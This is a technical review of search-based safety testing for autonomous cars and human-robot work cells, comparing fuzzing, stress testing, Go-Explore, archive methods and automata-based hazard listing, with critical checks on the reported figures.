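The five types differ in ways that would matter to an engineer. In one, another car overtakes and cuts in, and Apollo does not predict the manoeuvre in time. In another, Apollo mistakes two cars driving side by side for a single car in the next lane and accelerates into the car in its own lane. Two of the five types resemble accidents that companies had reported to the California authorities.

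AV-Fuzzer found all five types of violation in the first 20 hours. The next 180 hours produced 46 more violations, all variants of the same five. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the search was saturated. It may have been, but the extra hours used the same program, manoeuvres and measure of difference, so a sixth type that was hard to reach in the first 20 hours could have stayed hard to reach.

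It is also unclear how much the restarts contributed. Li and colleagues credit the local fuzzer with shortening the mean time to a violation by a factor of about 1.8, although their sentence reverses the direction. They give no such figure for a version without restarts. The genetic algorithm alone might have found several of the five types.

### Searching a grid of crashes

In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested a newer version of Apollo on a much smaller problem. Zhou took 143 recorded crashes in China, chose rear-end collisions because they were the most common type, and described them with four numbers: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the braking of the car in front. Dividing each number's range into steps gave 60,480 combinations.

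Zhou's algorithm shifts one of the four numbers at random and then moves to a nearby combination that it has not tested. Like simulated annealing, it sometimes accepts a less dangerous result. When it gets stuck, it shifts the number by at most 10 per cent of its range near a crash and by up to 80 per cent where there is little danger. Zhou reports a budget of 11,000 tests for each method.

| Method | Tests that ended in a crash | Share of known crashes found |
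|---|---|---|
| Zhou's adaptive search | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| The same without the search for nearby untested combinations | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random testing | 4.4% | 25.1% |

"Known" crashes are those that at least one of the four methods found, so 96.8 per cent overstates the coverage if all four missed some. As a rough check, 4.37 per cent of the random tests ended in a crash, so about 2,640 of the 60,480 combinations should do so.

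Zhou's figures are inconsistent on how many of those the adaptive search found. The search's crash rate over 11,000 tests gives about 2,530. But the other three rows imply only about 1,920 known crashes in total, and 96.8 per cent of that is about 1,860. The true coverage is therefore between 70 and 96 per cent. Even 70 per cent is far better than the 18 per cent that random testing should reach with the same number of tests.

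All of these crashes are rear-end collisions with one car ahead. Two crashes count as separate finds even if their only difference is half a metre per second in one car's speed. High coverage of this grid helps map when Apollo fails to stop in time, but it doesn't show whether Apollo has a different flaw.

### Rewards for dissimilar failures

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues encountered the problem of repeated failures in adaptive stress testing itself. In their scenario, two cars approach a crossing while a pedestrian starts from each side. A run fails if the first car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. MCTS controls the pedestrians and adds errors to the cars' sensor readings.

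The standard reward is zero for any failure. A run that ends without one loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. The reward also deducts points for every unlikely action, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one. In all 25 failures that the search returned, the first car stops well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walks up to it, which no driving software could prevent.

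Corso and colleagues then added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To compare two paths, they cut each into n segments, find the centre of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres:

D = (1/n) Σ ‖cᵢ − c′ᵢ‖

The bonus is the average of D over the best failures so far, multiplied by a weight the tester chooses. With the same number of iterations, in 15 of the 25 failures a pedestrian still walked up to a stopped car. But in four, the first car braked too little for a pedestrian on the crossing, and in six, the second car followed the first too closely. The last two kinds may come from real flaws in the driving software, and the search with the standard reward had found neither.

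This bonus has no effect until the search has found a failure. A run that ends without one gets the same score as before, so the bonus would not have helped the robot-cell search that settled beside the sensor mat.

A tester could instead lower the score of every run that resembles an earlier near-miss, but would then have to decide how similar a run must be to be penalised. In the earlier example, a worker touches the arm harmlessly when walking at 1.0 metres per second and is hit hard at 1.4. A penalty on all speeds within 0.5 metres per second of 1.0 would also push the search away from the hazard.

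In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of RSS, the safe-distance model, for part of the run. Most collisions found with the standard reward were not the car's fault, but in every collision found with the new reward, the car had broken the rules, usually for more than a quarter of the run. Excluding an uninteresting kind of failure is more direct than rewarding variety when a tester can describe that failure precisely.

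### Novelty search and archives

*Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed in evolutionary computing, drops the risk measure altogether. It scores a behaviour by its average distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

novelty = (1/k) Σ dist(x, xᵢ)

Suppose the search in the sensor-mat cell represents each run by the point where the worker reaches in, measured in metres from the middle of the cell. Three earlier runs reached in on the right, at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres. With k = 3, another run at 2.0 has a novelty of 0.07, while one on the left at −2.0 has a novelty of 4. Once the search has visited the permitted contact on the right a few times, further runs there earn little reward for novelty.

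The drawback of novelty search is that it rewards new behaviour whether or not it is dangerous. Most new behaviours in a workplace are harmless, such as a worker standing in an unvisited corner of the room.

*MAP-Elites*, an algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, keeps the risk measure but limits the competition. The tester chooses a few features that describe a run and divides them into a grid. Each cell of the grid stores the highest-scoring run of its kind. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

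1. Pick a stored run at random.
2. Change it slightly and simulate the result.
3. Work out which cell the new run belongs to.
4. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the run already in it.

For the sensor-mat cell, the features could be the side from which the worker approaches (left, front or right) and which of the eight actions brings them closest to the robot, which gives 24 archive cells. The permitted contact on the right can fill only one of them. A run that passes the left end of the mat and stops half a metre from the arm has a lower score, but it stays in the archive because it competes only with other runs that approach from the left and come closest on the same action. The algorithm keeps returning to it, and a small change may lead to the harmful collision. Niching methods also protect low-scoring routes, but they set the boundaries from the scores,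 whereas here the tester sets them in advance.

If the tester had chosen walking speed and the angle of the worker's lean as features, runs from the left and the right would share cells. The permitted contact would then replace the close pass on the left, as in an ordinary search. To choose good features, the tester needs some idea of what separates one hazard from another, and may not have it before the search.

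### What variety costs

Each run used to fill a new cell leaves one fewer for finding worse versions of a known danger. A budget of 320 runs gives each of the 24 cells about 13. If the tester also separates three walking speeds and four regions of the body, there are 288 cells and barely one run for each. The archive would then show many kinds of behaviour but give little indication of how dangerous each could become.

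In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) measured the number, spread and severity of failures separately. Their search controls one car, which has to make the cars behind it crash without being involved in the crash. They compared reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of behaviours, keeps the best and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. They tested both methods on a single-lane platoon and a multi-lane road, with 1,000 samples and four repetitions in each case.

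| Test and measure | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon: failures found | 527.75 | 103.75 |
| Platoon: discrepancy (lower means more even coverage) | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| Platoon: risk score (higher means more severe) | 0.174 | 0.113 |
| Multi-lane: failures found | 117.75 | 154.75 |
| Multi-lane: discrepancy | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Multi-lane: risk score | 0.233 | 0.402 |

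In both tests, the method with the more even coverage had the lower risk score. This fits the idea that more variety means less severity, but doesn't prove it, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Reinforcement learning did slightly better in both tests on dispersion, a second measure of coverage.

Finding more failures doesn't mean finding a wider spread of them either. In the platoon, reinforcement learning found a fifth as many failures but covered the space slightly better. Its lead on the multi-lane road depends on comparing the methods per sample rather than per unit of time. A simulation there took 7.2 seconds with reinforcement learning and 2.2 with cross-entropy, so cross-entropy found about two and a half times as many failures per hour of simulation.

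Any count of distinct failures depends on what the tester treats as different. The path distance that Corso and colleagues used does not distinguish between two cars that follow the same path at different constant speeds, so a collision at 10 km/h and one at 50 km/h could count as identical. It also rates two pedestrians' paths as far apart if they walk up to the same stopped car from opposite sides, although an engineer would call that one failure.

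*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) instead removes duplicates after the search, by grouping violations with similar features. In tests on Apollo, it found 1,146 unique violations, compared with 7 for AV-Fuzzer and 37 for another tool, AutoFuzz. The comparison is uneven because *SCENORITA* places 10 to 30 other road users in each run, while AV-Fuzzer uses two. Besides collisions, it also checks for speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking, which the other two tools do not check for. Its total counts all violations equally, so a stop that makes a passenger feel sick adds as much as a crash.

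## Searching onward from near-misses

Restarts and novelty rewards send a search away from a near-miss. Other methods continue from the near-miss, because the situation is already dangerous and a small change might turn it into a collision. Near-misses are also much more common than collisions, as Naziri and Stocco (2025) point out in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They calculate that DriveFuzz, an established testing tool, needed about 19 minutes for each violation it found. A search that discards every run without a violation wastes most of its computing time.

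To continue searching from a near-miss, these methods usually keep the first part of the run and change what follows. A local search such as Nelder-Mead instead adjusts a parameter like walking speed and reruns the whole behaviour.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, developed the best-known version of this idea for video games in which points are rare. The algorithm starts with an archive that contains only the starting state, and then repeats four steps:

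1. Choose a stored state, preferring those that the search has rarely visited or that recently led to something new.
2. Return to that state without making any random changes on the way.
3. Act at random from there.
4. Store each new kind of state, together with the actions that led to it. If the archive already has a state of that kind, keep the better-scoring or shorter route.

The algorithm groups similar states into cells to determine what counts as a new kind of state. In the games, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and puts states with identical shrunken images in the same cell.

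Step 2 deals with a problem that Ecoffet and colleagues call *derailment*. Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally replacing an action with a random one, which makes it hard to get back to a distant state. If an algorithm replaces 5 per cent of its actions, it repeats a sequence of 80 actions without a change less than 2 per cent of the time. The archive deals with *detachment*, in which a search turns to one promising area and loses the ability to return to another.

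In the robot cell, only one random continuation in 46,656 contains three particular actions in a row. If the search could store the state after each correct action and continue from there, it would need about 36 tries per action, or 108 in total. This assumes that each correct action leads to a new cell and that the search always returns to the latest one, which is optimistic.

On the game Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged about 43,800 points without game-specific knowledge, while the best earlier algorithms averaged about 11,500. Standard MCTS scores zero on the same game. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) also ran tests on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO, the algorithm Huck used for the mobile robot, never received a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all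 four shelves, but it needed about 20 million frames. A robot-cell search with 320 runs of eight actions covers only 2,560 steps.

The exploration phase produces a fixed list of actions, which may stop working if conditions change slightly. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to follow the path despite random disturbances. It uses the *backward algorithm*, which starts training near the end of the path. Each time the network does at least as well as the original path from the current starting point, that point moves one step earlier, until the network can follow the whole path.

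### A car and a pedestrian

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies Go-Explore to adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. In the simulation, a car approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. At each step, the search chooses six numbers, two components each for the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity.

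The reward has the same form as the one Corso and colleagues started from, with a fixed penalty for a run without a failure, a distance term that adds to that penalty, and a deduction for every unusual action. The deductions for unusual actions can lead a search away from failures. A well-developed car copes with ordinary pedestrians, so only a series of unusual actions will cause a collision. Without the distance term, a run in which the pedestrian behaves as expected and the car stops in good time loses little more than the fixed penalty. If the pedestrian instead hesitates, then runs and is nearly hit, the run also loses a further amount for each unusual action. The near-miss therefore scores worse than the uneventful run, and a search that follows the score learns to choose ordinary pedestrian behavior.

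The distance term can counteract this, but Koren and Kochenderfer switched it off in two of their three scenarios because testers do not always have such a measure. They compared Go-Explore with MCTS and deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the actions.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term | On | Off | Off |
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
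| Steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Found failures | None | None |
| MCTS | Found failures | Found failures | None |
| Go-Explore | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |

The medium and hard scenarios cover the same five seconds of traffic, but the hard one halves the time step. This doubles the number of choices from 300 to 600, which was enough to make MCTS fail. Go-Explore gave the weakest results in the easy scenario, where deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failure. In the medium scenario, MCTS found likelier failures than Go-Explore did. Koren and Kochenderfer report only one outcome for each method and scenario, so the miss rates are unknown.

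They also grouped states differently from the original Go-Explore. They treated the simulator as a black box, so they defined a cell by only the time step and the latest action. If one pedestrian speeds up at step 20 on the pavement and another does so in front of the car, both fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only one of the two routes. As with a poorly chosen MAP-Elites grid, runs at opposite ends of the sensor mat could end up in the same cell. Adding the pedestrian's position to the cell would keep both routes, but the search would need access to that position.

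Koren and Kochenderfer return to a stored state by replaying all the actions that led there, so the return takes as much simulation as the first visit. A simulator that can save and restore its complete state makes this replay unnecessary.

They then used the backward algorithm to look for likelier versions of the failures each method had found, and it improved on all of them. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) proposes using the algorithm to reduce the number of detailed simulation runs. A search first finds candidate failures in a simulator that needs less compute, though some may be artefacts of that simulator's inaccuracy. The backward algorithm then uses the candidates as starting paths in the detailed simulator.

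### Cutting out the risky seconds

Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, begins with a complete drive in which nothing went wrong. A *forecaster* searches the recorded motion for moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path. If the paths did not cross, it adds small errors to the car's speed and direction and checks whether any of the altered paths would have come within two metres. It then ranks the moments by collision risk.

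A *clipper* rebuilds the scene for 3 or 5 seconds on either side of each chosen moment. A *mutator* makes four variants of each clip by swapping the nearest vehicle for another model, which may be faster, or changing its steering angle.

Naziri and Stocco tested two driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, on routes that each had completed without a violation. To see how much the forecaster helps, they replaced it with two alternatives. One chose moments at random. The other was SelfOracle, which trains a neural network to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of danger. The experiments took 34,416 simulations and produced more than 609 failures. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average numbers of collisions were:

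| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found about 129 per cent more collisions than random choice and 38 per cent more than SelfOracle. Naziri and Stocco report this as up to 6.74 per cent additional failures, which corresponds to 122 collisions in 1,811 test cases. Most of the advantage came from InterFuser. On TransFuser, the difference from random choice was very small compared with the variation between results.

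Closeness alone was a poorer guide than the full forecast. When Naziri and Stocco selected moments on InterFuser only because another road user was nearby, 335 moments led to 30 collisions, while the full ranking produced 93 collisions from 274 moments. Paths that almost cross therefore seem to be a better sign than closeness that a small change will cause a crash.

Even so, the ranking left out many useful starting points. Naziri and Stocco also made a clip around almost every second of the InterFuser drives. With ten-second clips, this exhaustive search found 233 collisions, while Foresee found 94, or 40 per cent as many. With six-second clips, Foresee found 27 per cent as many. The exhaustive clips overlap, so some may have produced the same collision more than once. Foresee also found about four times as many collisions per hour. But some of the collisions grew out of encounters in which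 the vehicles had been more than 150 metres apart, and a search that continues only from obvious near-misses would not have started from those encounters.

The counts also include every collision, whether or not the driving system could have prevented it. The mutator can set any steering angle the simulator accepts. Sideways collisions with other vehicles were the most common kind, and a car could cause one by swerving into its neighbour at the last moment, whatever the neighbour's software did.

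Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, also reuse drives without failures, but their tool, GenBo, can start from any state along the drive, not just a near-miss. It gradually changes the tested car's position, speed and direction until the car can no longer stay in its lane. It then narrows the change down to two nearly identical states, one that the car recovers from and one that it does not. GenBo checks that the car is in its lane, below a maximum speed and roughly aligned with the road. These checks don't prove that the car would ever get into such a state by itself, so an engineer still has to find a way for it to happen.

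### Conflicts before collisions

In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize searches that stay close to known near-misses. They argue that a genetic algorithm that ranks traffic situations by distance keeps choosing the same few close encounters as parents for the next generation, and that it finds more collisions, but mostly of one type. Their main example is AV-Fuzzer, whose local fuzzer fills a population with copies of a near-miss.

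Chen and colleagues' own method first looks for *conflicts*, which they define as two vehicles approaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. This definition covers a lot of ordinary driving, such as a car following another at a two-second gap, which few people would call a near-miss.

The first stage uses a genetic algorithm that scores each traffic situation by its number of conflicts. It also looks for places that two vehicles reach up to 15 seconds apart. To turn one of these into a conflict, it changes the other vehicle's speed by 1 metre per second from the start of the run until that vehicle reaches the shared place. After five rounds, the situation with the most conflicts goes to the second stage, which tries to turn them into collisions. This stage changes speeds only shortly before a conflict, for example by making the vehicle in front brake. Its score is

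F = (1/N) Σ (3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min)

where N is the number of conflicts, Δtᵢ is the time gap in conflict i, and Δt_min is the smallest gap. Suppose a situation has conflicts with gaps of 1 and 2.5 seconds, which gives a score of 3.25. If a change removes the milder conflict and leaves the other as it was, the score rises to 4. The second stage can therefore lose some of the variety that the first stage built up. To counter this, it works on the conflict with the smallest gap only half the time and otherwise chooses one at random.

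Chen and colleagues tested Apollo on a straight road with two other vehicles. They gave each method 1,600 search steps and repeated each search three times. MOSAT, one of the comparison tools, uses several scores at once and changes driving actions in groups.

| Method | Collisions | Collision types | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
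| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 | – |
| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 | – |

The two-stage method and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage method found more than twice as many types of collision. On unrestricted roads, it averaged 13 types, compared with 11 for Legend, a tool that builds its tests from real accident reports. Legend found its first collision sooner.

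Li and colleagues claimed that AV-Fuzzer had saturated after finding five types of violation in 20 hours. In Chen and colleagues' tests, AV-Fuzzer again stopped at five or six types, but another search of the same road kept finding more, which shows that a search can stop finding new types long before it has found them all. The two studies used different versions of Apollo and different classifications, so their counts are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues classified the collisions by watching how the vehicles moved, so another team might have counted differently.

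In one case, three types of collision came from the same parent situation. One vehicle changed lanes and then drove straight, which created several conflicts with the Apollo car at different places and times. Continuing the search from one situation can therefore lead to varied results if it contains several separate dangers.

Types don't measure severity, and neither the number of conflicts nor the time gap accounts for impact speed. Koren and Kochenderfer ranked failures by likelihood rather than severity, and Naziri and Stocco counted collisions. Their experiments show that continuing the search can find more failures, or failures that other methods miss, but they don't show whether those failures are worse.

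### What the stored state still allows

A search that resumes from a stored state can change only what happens after that state. If every route to the worse hazard requires a different earlier choice, the search cannot reach it from there, no matter how many runs it uses.

For the simulated worker in the robot-cell experiments, the choice of stored state has these consequences:

| State stored after | Actions left | Possible continuations | Distance the worker can still walk |
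|---|---|---|---|
| 0 actions | 8 | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 m |
| 2 actions | 6 | 2.2 billion | 1.9 m |
| 4 actions | 4 | 1.7 million | 1.3 m |
| 6 actions | 2 | 1,296 | 0.6 m |

With 320 runs, the search can cover about a quarter of the continuations after six actions, but a negligible share of those after two. A late starting point is therefore best when a different lean or one more step would turn a permitted contact into a harmful one. It does not help with the sensor mat, where the permitted collision is at one end and the harmful one is at the other. A worker who has walked right for four actions needs the other four just to get back.

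Go-Explore avoids this dead end because its archive includes the starting state and every stored state always has some chance of being selected, so the search can always go back and send the worker to the left. But from the starting state, that hazard is as hard to find as before. If random search spent half of its 320 runs continuing from states on the right, its chance of missing the hazard would rise from 40 to about 63 per cent. Stored states on the left would help, but the archive would have none until a run had gone that way.

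Foresee goes back 3 or 5 seconds before the risky moment. With up to four moments per route, the longer clips produced more collisions than the shorter ones, 94 compared with 73 on InterFuser and 28 compared with 8 on TransFuser. This may be because an earlier start leaves more room for change, although the longer clips also continue for longer after the risky moment. In the exhaustive search, however, the shorter clips produced more collisions. Neither length would help if the hazard depended on a turn the car took a minute earlier. Chen and colleagues' first stage is less restricted in this way because it can change a vehicle's speed from the start of a run.

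Storing early states is also not enough if the search rarely chooses them. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, a relative of subset simulation, runs a group of simulations and repeatedly drops the one that has made the least progress. It replaces that simulation with a copy of a more advanced one, which then continues at random. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) tests the method on a particle that can travel between two valleys through an upper or a lower channel, using 100 simulations per search.

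When the score was the particle's horizontal position, at least 98 per cent of successful searches reached the target only through the lower channel. When the score was distance from the starting point, about half used only the upper channel and about half only the lower. The score therefore influenced which channel a search used, but with either score, no more than 3 per cent of successful searches used both. Running more simulations per search makes a search more likely to retain both routes.

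The drawback of the distance score was that many simulations that took the upper channel got stuck in a dip along the way. In the hardest version of the test, 62 per cent of searches with this score reached the target at all, compared with 92 per cent with horizontal position.

States with equal scores can also differ in how useful they are as starting points. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) gives an example in which some states are 100 times as likely to lead to the target as others at the same threshold. A search could use these probabilities to choose its starting points, but estimating them requires running many continuations from each state. A tester with a few hundred runs could instead reserve a fixed share for early states and use the rest to continue from near-misses.

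## Listing dangerous sequences on an abstract model before simulating

The remedies so far all use simulation runs to learn which behaviours to simulate further. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, choose the behaviours before the first simulation and without a risk measure. They model the worker, the robot and the safety rule simply enough that a computer can work out every sequence of actions that might end in a collision. Then they simulate those sequences in detail.

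This two-layer method avoids the trade-off between detail and exhaustiveness. The simple model contains only facts such as whether the robot is running and whether the worker is reaching into its workspace, so a program can check all of its states. The detailed simulation is still needed to distinguish a light touch from a crushing blow, because the simple model represents them identically.

### Automata and synthesis

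An *automaton* consists of states and of *events* that lead from one state to another. A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and one event, pressing it. Huck and colleagues add variables, such as the position of a workpiece, and conditions on events, such as that a worker can put down a part only while holding it. A program combines the automata of worker and robot by tracking both at once, and an event they share, such as pressing the start button, changes the state of both at the same time.

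*Synthesis* comes from supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems of this kind. Normally, an engineer marks the states that the system should be able to reach, such as "product finished". The synthesis algorithm then removes every state that cannot lead to a marked one. It removes no more than necessary, so the result keeps every sequence that ends in a marked state.

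Huck and colleagues mark collisions instead of finished products. The algorithm then returns every event sequence that leads to a collision in the simple model.

Engineers more often check automata with a *model checker*, which typically returns one sequence that breaks the rule. Someone then has to inspect that sequence, repair the model and run the checker again. Huck argues in his dissertation that this would take too long here, because a deliberately simple model produces many sequences that turn out to be harmless.

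### The override button

In the main example, a worker fetches a part from a storage table, puts it in front of a robot, walks back to the middle of the room and uses a control panel to start the robot. Later the worker stops the robot and returns the part to the table. A laser scanner stops the robot when somebody comes near, but the panel has a button that starts the robot in an override mode, in which the scanner has no effect.

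Huck and colleagues added this button as a deliberate flaw and concede that a real workplace is unlikely to have one. Their second deliberate flaw is that the robot takes some time to stop, so a fast worker can reach it while it is still moving.

The automaton for the safety rule has two states, safe and collision. A collision can occur whenever the robot is running while the worker reaches into the shared workspace. The complete model has 90 states and 182 transitions between them. One of the sequences it contains is:

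| Step | Worker's action | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses the override start button | Robot is running, scanner has no effect |
| 2 | Withdraws the hand | – |
| 3 | Walks to the storage table | – |
| 4 | Picks up the part | Part is in the worker's hands |
| 5 | Withdraws the hand | – |
| 6 | Walks back to the middle | – |
| 7 | Walks to the robot | Worker is in the scanner zone |
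| 8 | Puts the part down | Worker is in the workspace of a running robot |

A worker in the model can walk to the table and back any number of times, so there are infinitely many sequences. Huck and colleagues kept those with at most ten events, which left 22.

Tracing the published automata by hand also gives 22 sequences, and in all of them the worker starts the robot before fetching the part. Two sequences have eight actions, and the other 20 have two more, such as an extra walk or a second press of a button.

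The list leaves out a more ordinary mistake because the method is exhaustive only up to the chosen length. A worker who follows the normal workflow but forgets to stop the robot before taking the part out needs 12 actions to reach a collision. Huck's dissertation gives the limit as 12 actions, but a list of all 12-action sequences would contain more than 22.

### Why the timing stays open

The automata have no clock. When the worker enters the scanner zone, a safety stop becomes possible, but the model does not specify when it happens. The synthesis therefore has to include sequences in which the worker reaches the robot before it stops.

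In 11 of the 22 sequences, the worker last started the robot in normal mode, so the scanner still works. If the model stopped the robot the instant somebody entered the zone, the synthesis would drop these 11, including every sequence that exposes the slow stop. An engineer could add durations to the model, but that would make it larger, and the engineer would have to guess how long each event takes.

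Huck applies the same caution to other parts of the simple model. The model contains no forces, so every contact with a running robot counts as a collision. It divides the room into coarse areas, and the modeller should make each area larger than the space the worker or robot really occupies.

The simulation then determines the timing, but only if the robot is free to react. Huck and colleagues give an example with four events: the worker starts the robot, the worker approaches, the robot stops, and the worker enters the workspace. Replaying all four in order would always stop the robot before the worker enters, however slow the real stop is. They therefore replay only the worker's three actions and let the simulated robot respond according to its own program and stopping time.

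Each sequence leaves open how fast the worker walks and exactly where the part goes, so it needs several runs. Huck divides the runs equally, so with 500 runs, each of 22 sequences gets 22, even if its first run has a low score. He also suggests giving more runs to sequences with a high first score, but that would bring back the risk that runs go to near-misses instead of a worse hazard.

Huck did not try the method on the cell with the sensor mat, where a search settled on a permitted collision. Using a model with separate areas to the left and right of that cell, the method would list both the permitted collision and the harmful one, so the first could not draw simulation runs away from the second. If the modeller had treated the two sides as one area, the list would not distinguish the two collisions.

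### Comparison with searching in simulation

Huck and colleagues compared the method with MCTS and random sampling in two workplaces. Scenario A has the override button. In scenario B, which resembles a real application in a German car plant, a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox. The robot could crush the worker's hand while inserting a gearwheel, or hit the worker's head with its elbow joint. Each method searched each workplace ten times, with 500 runs per search. Huck's dissertation adds scenario C, the gearbox workplace with a light curtain that stops the robot too slowly.

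According to the dissertation, MCTS and random sampling also used an automaton, but only the worker's. Huck calls the guided version *automata-constrained search*. The program updates the automaton alongside the simulation and offers the search only actions that are possible next. This keeps out impossible sequences, as the table of allowed steps did in the workflow study when it cut 4,096 sequences to 266. The two-layer method also removes possible sequences that never reach a collision in the model:

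| Scenario | Possible sequences | Listed as dangerous | Runs for each listed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: override button | 17,441 | 22 | 22 |
| B: gearbox | 366 | 83 | 6 |
| C: gearbox with light curtain | 366 | 83 | 6 |

The two-layer method found the most unsafe sequences in all three scenarios. MCTS beat random sampling in scenarios A and C, where unsafe sequences were rare, but did worse in B, where they were common.

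Simple arithmetic supports Huck's explanation that a broad sample works well when unsafe sequences are common. In scenario B, 500 random draws cover about 273 of the 366 possible sequences, while many MCTS runs repeat earlier sequences. To check the explanation, Huck varied how quickly the light curtain stopped the robot. With no stop, MCTS found fewer unsafe sequences than random sampling. As the stop became faster and collisions rarer, MCTS found more than random sampling.

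The results for severity are less clear. Huck chose walking speeds and positions for the listed sequences either at random or by trying extreme values first, starting with every parameter at its maximum because fast movements leave the robot less time to react. With extreme values, the unsafe sequences had a clearly higher average risk score than those found by MCTS or random sampling. With random values, their average was slightly lower. The more severe collisions therefore seem to come more from the extreme values than from the list. MCTS might have done as well with the same values, but Huck did not test that.

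Starting with extreme values can also miss hazards that appear only at intermediate speeds. Three parameters have eight combinations of extreme values, so the six runs per sequence in scenarios B and C would not cover even those.

The synthesis took at most a second, while 500 simulations took about half an hour. Neither figure includes the time an engineer needs to build the automata, and Huck names this extra work as a drawback of the method.

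### False alarms and missed alarms

The simple model can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a listed sequence that no simulation confirmed as unsafe. A *missed alarm* is a sequence that proved unsafe in simulation but was not on the list.

| Scenario | Confirmed | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: override button | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| B: gearbox | 44 | 39 | 11 |
| C: gearbox with light curtain | 13 | 70 | 0 |

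(The counts for A and B come from the 2022 paper. A table in the dissertation has 21 confirmed sequences for A, and 45 confirmed and 38 false alarms for B.)

In scenario B, most false alarms came from the coarse division of the workspace. In scenario C, leaving the timing open added more, because the model has to allow for a light curtain that reacts too late. The 70 harmless sequences in C wasted about 420 of the 500 runs, yet the method still found more unsafe sequences than the methods it was compared with. Some false alarms may also be real hazards that appear only at speeds nobody simulated.

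Missed alarms matter more, because the hazard never reaches the simulator. In one missed alarm from scenario B, the worker bends over the workpiece and accidentally presses the start button with an elbow, and the robot starts and hits the worker's head. In the automata, only the event "press button" can start the robot, so a sequence without that event looked safe. In the simulator, the button is an object that any part of the body can touch, and MCTS found the collision.

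The 11 missed alarms are a minimum, because Huck could count only those that MCTS or random sampling found. An exact count would require simulating every possible sequence at every speed and position. The list contained 44 of the 55 unsafe sequences known in scenario B, or 80 per cent.

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes simple models that are *conservative*, meaning they cover everything the detailed system can do. Such a model cannot satisfy a safety rule that the detailed system breaks. Huck and colleagues' model was conservative about time, space and force, but not about what can press a button. To cover a press by the elbow, the model would have to let the robot start whenever the worker leans over the table. This would lengthen the list of dangerous sequences, and the modeller would have to think of the elbow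 first.

Huck warns that a forgotten transition or variable update in the automata may also remove dangerous behaviour from the list without anyone noticing. Even an intended condition can do this. In scenario A, the worker cannot press any button while holding the part, so a worker who starts the robot with the part in one hand never appears on the list. MCTS would not find this behaviour either, because it used the same automaton for the worker.

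### Splitting the budget

Huck and colleagues suggest dividing the runs between the two-layer method and a method such as MCTS that searches only in simulation. The list ensures that every sequence the engineer could foresee gets some runs. The simulation-only search can find interactions that nobody put into the model, such as the elbow on the button.

In scenario B, three runs for each of the 83 listed sequences would use 249 of the 500 runs and leave 251 for MCTS. The 11 missed sequences came from 20 searches totalling 10,000 runs, so 251 runs might find only some of them. Huck and colleagues did not test splitting the runs between the list and MCTS.

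Huck's dissertation proposes a closer combination, in which MCTS starts with a tree that already contains the listed sequences. The search could then try variations on these sequences, including some that the simple model classifies as safe. This is also untested, and the search would still favour branches with high average scores, so it could again settle on a near-miss.

For a workplace as small as scenario B, a tester may not need the list. Simulating all 366 possible sequences at eight settings each would take 2,928 runs, or about three hours at the speed Huck and colleagues report. These runs would include the sequences their model missed, though not necessarily at the speeds that make them dangerous. In scenario A, the same approach would take almost six days, so narrowing down the sequences first saves far more time.

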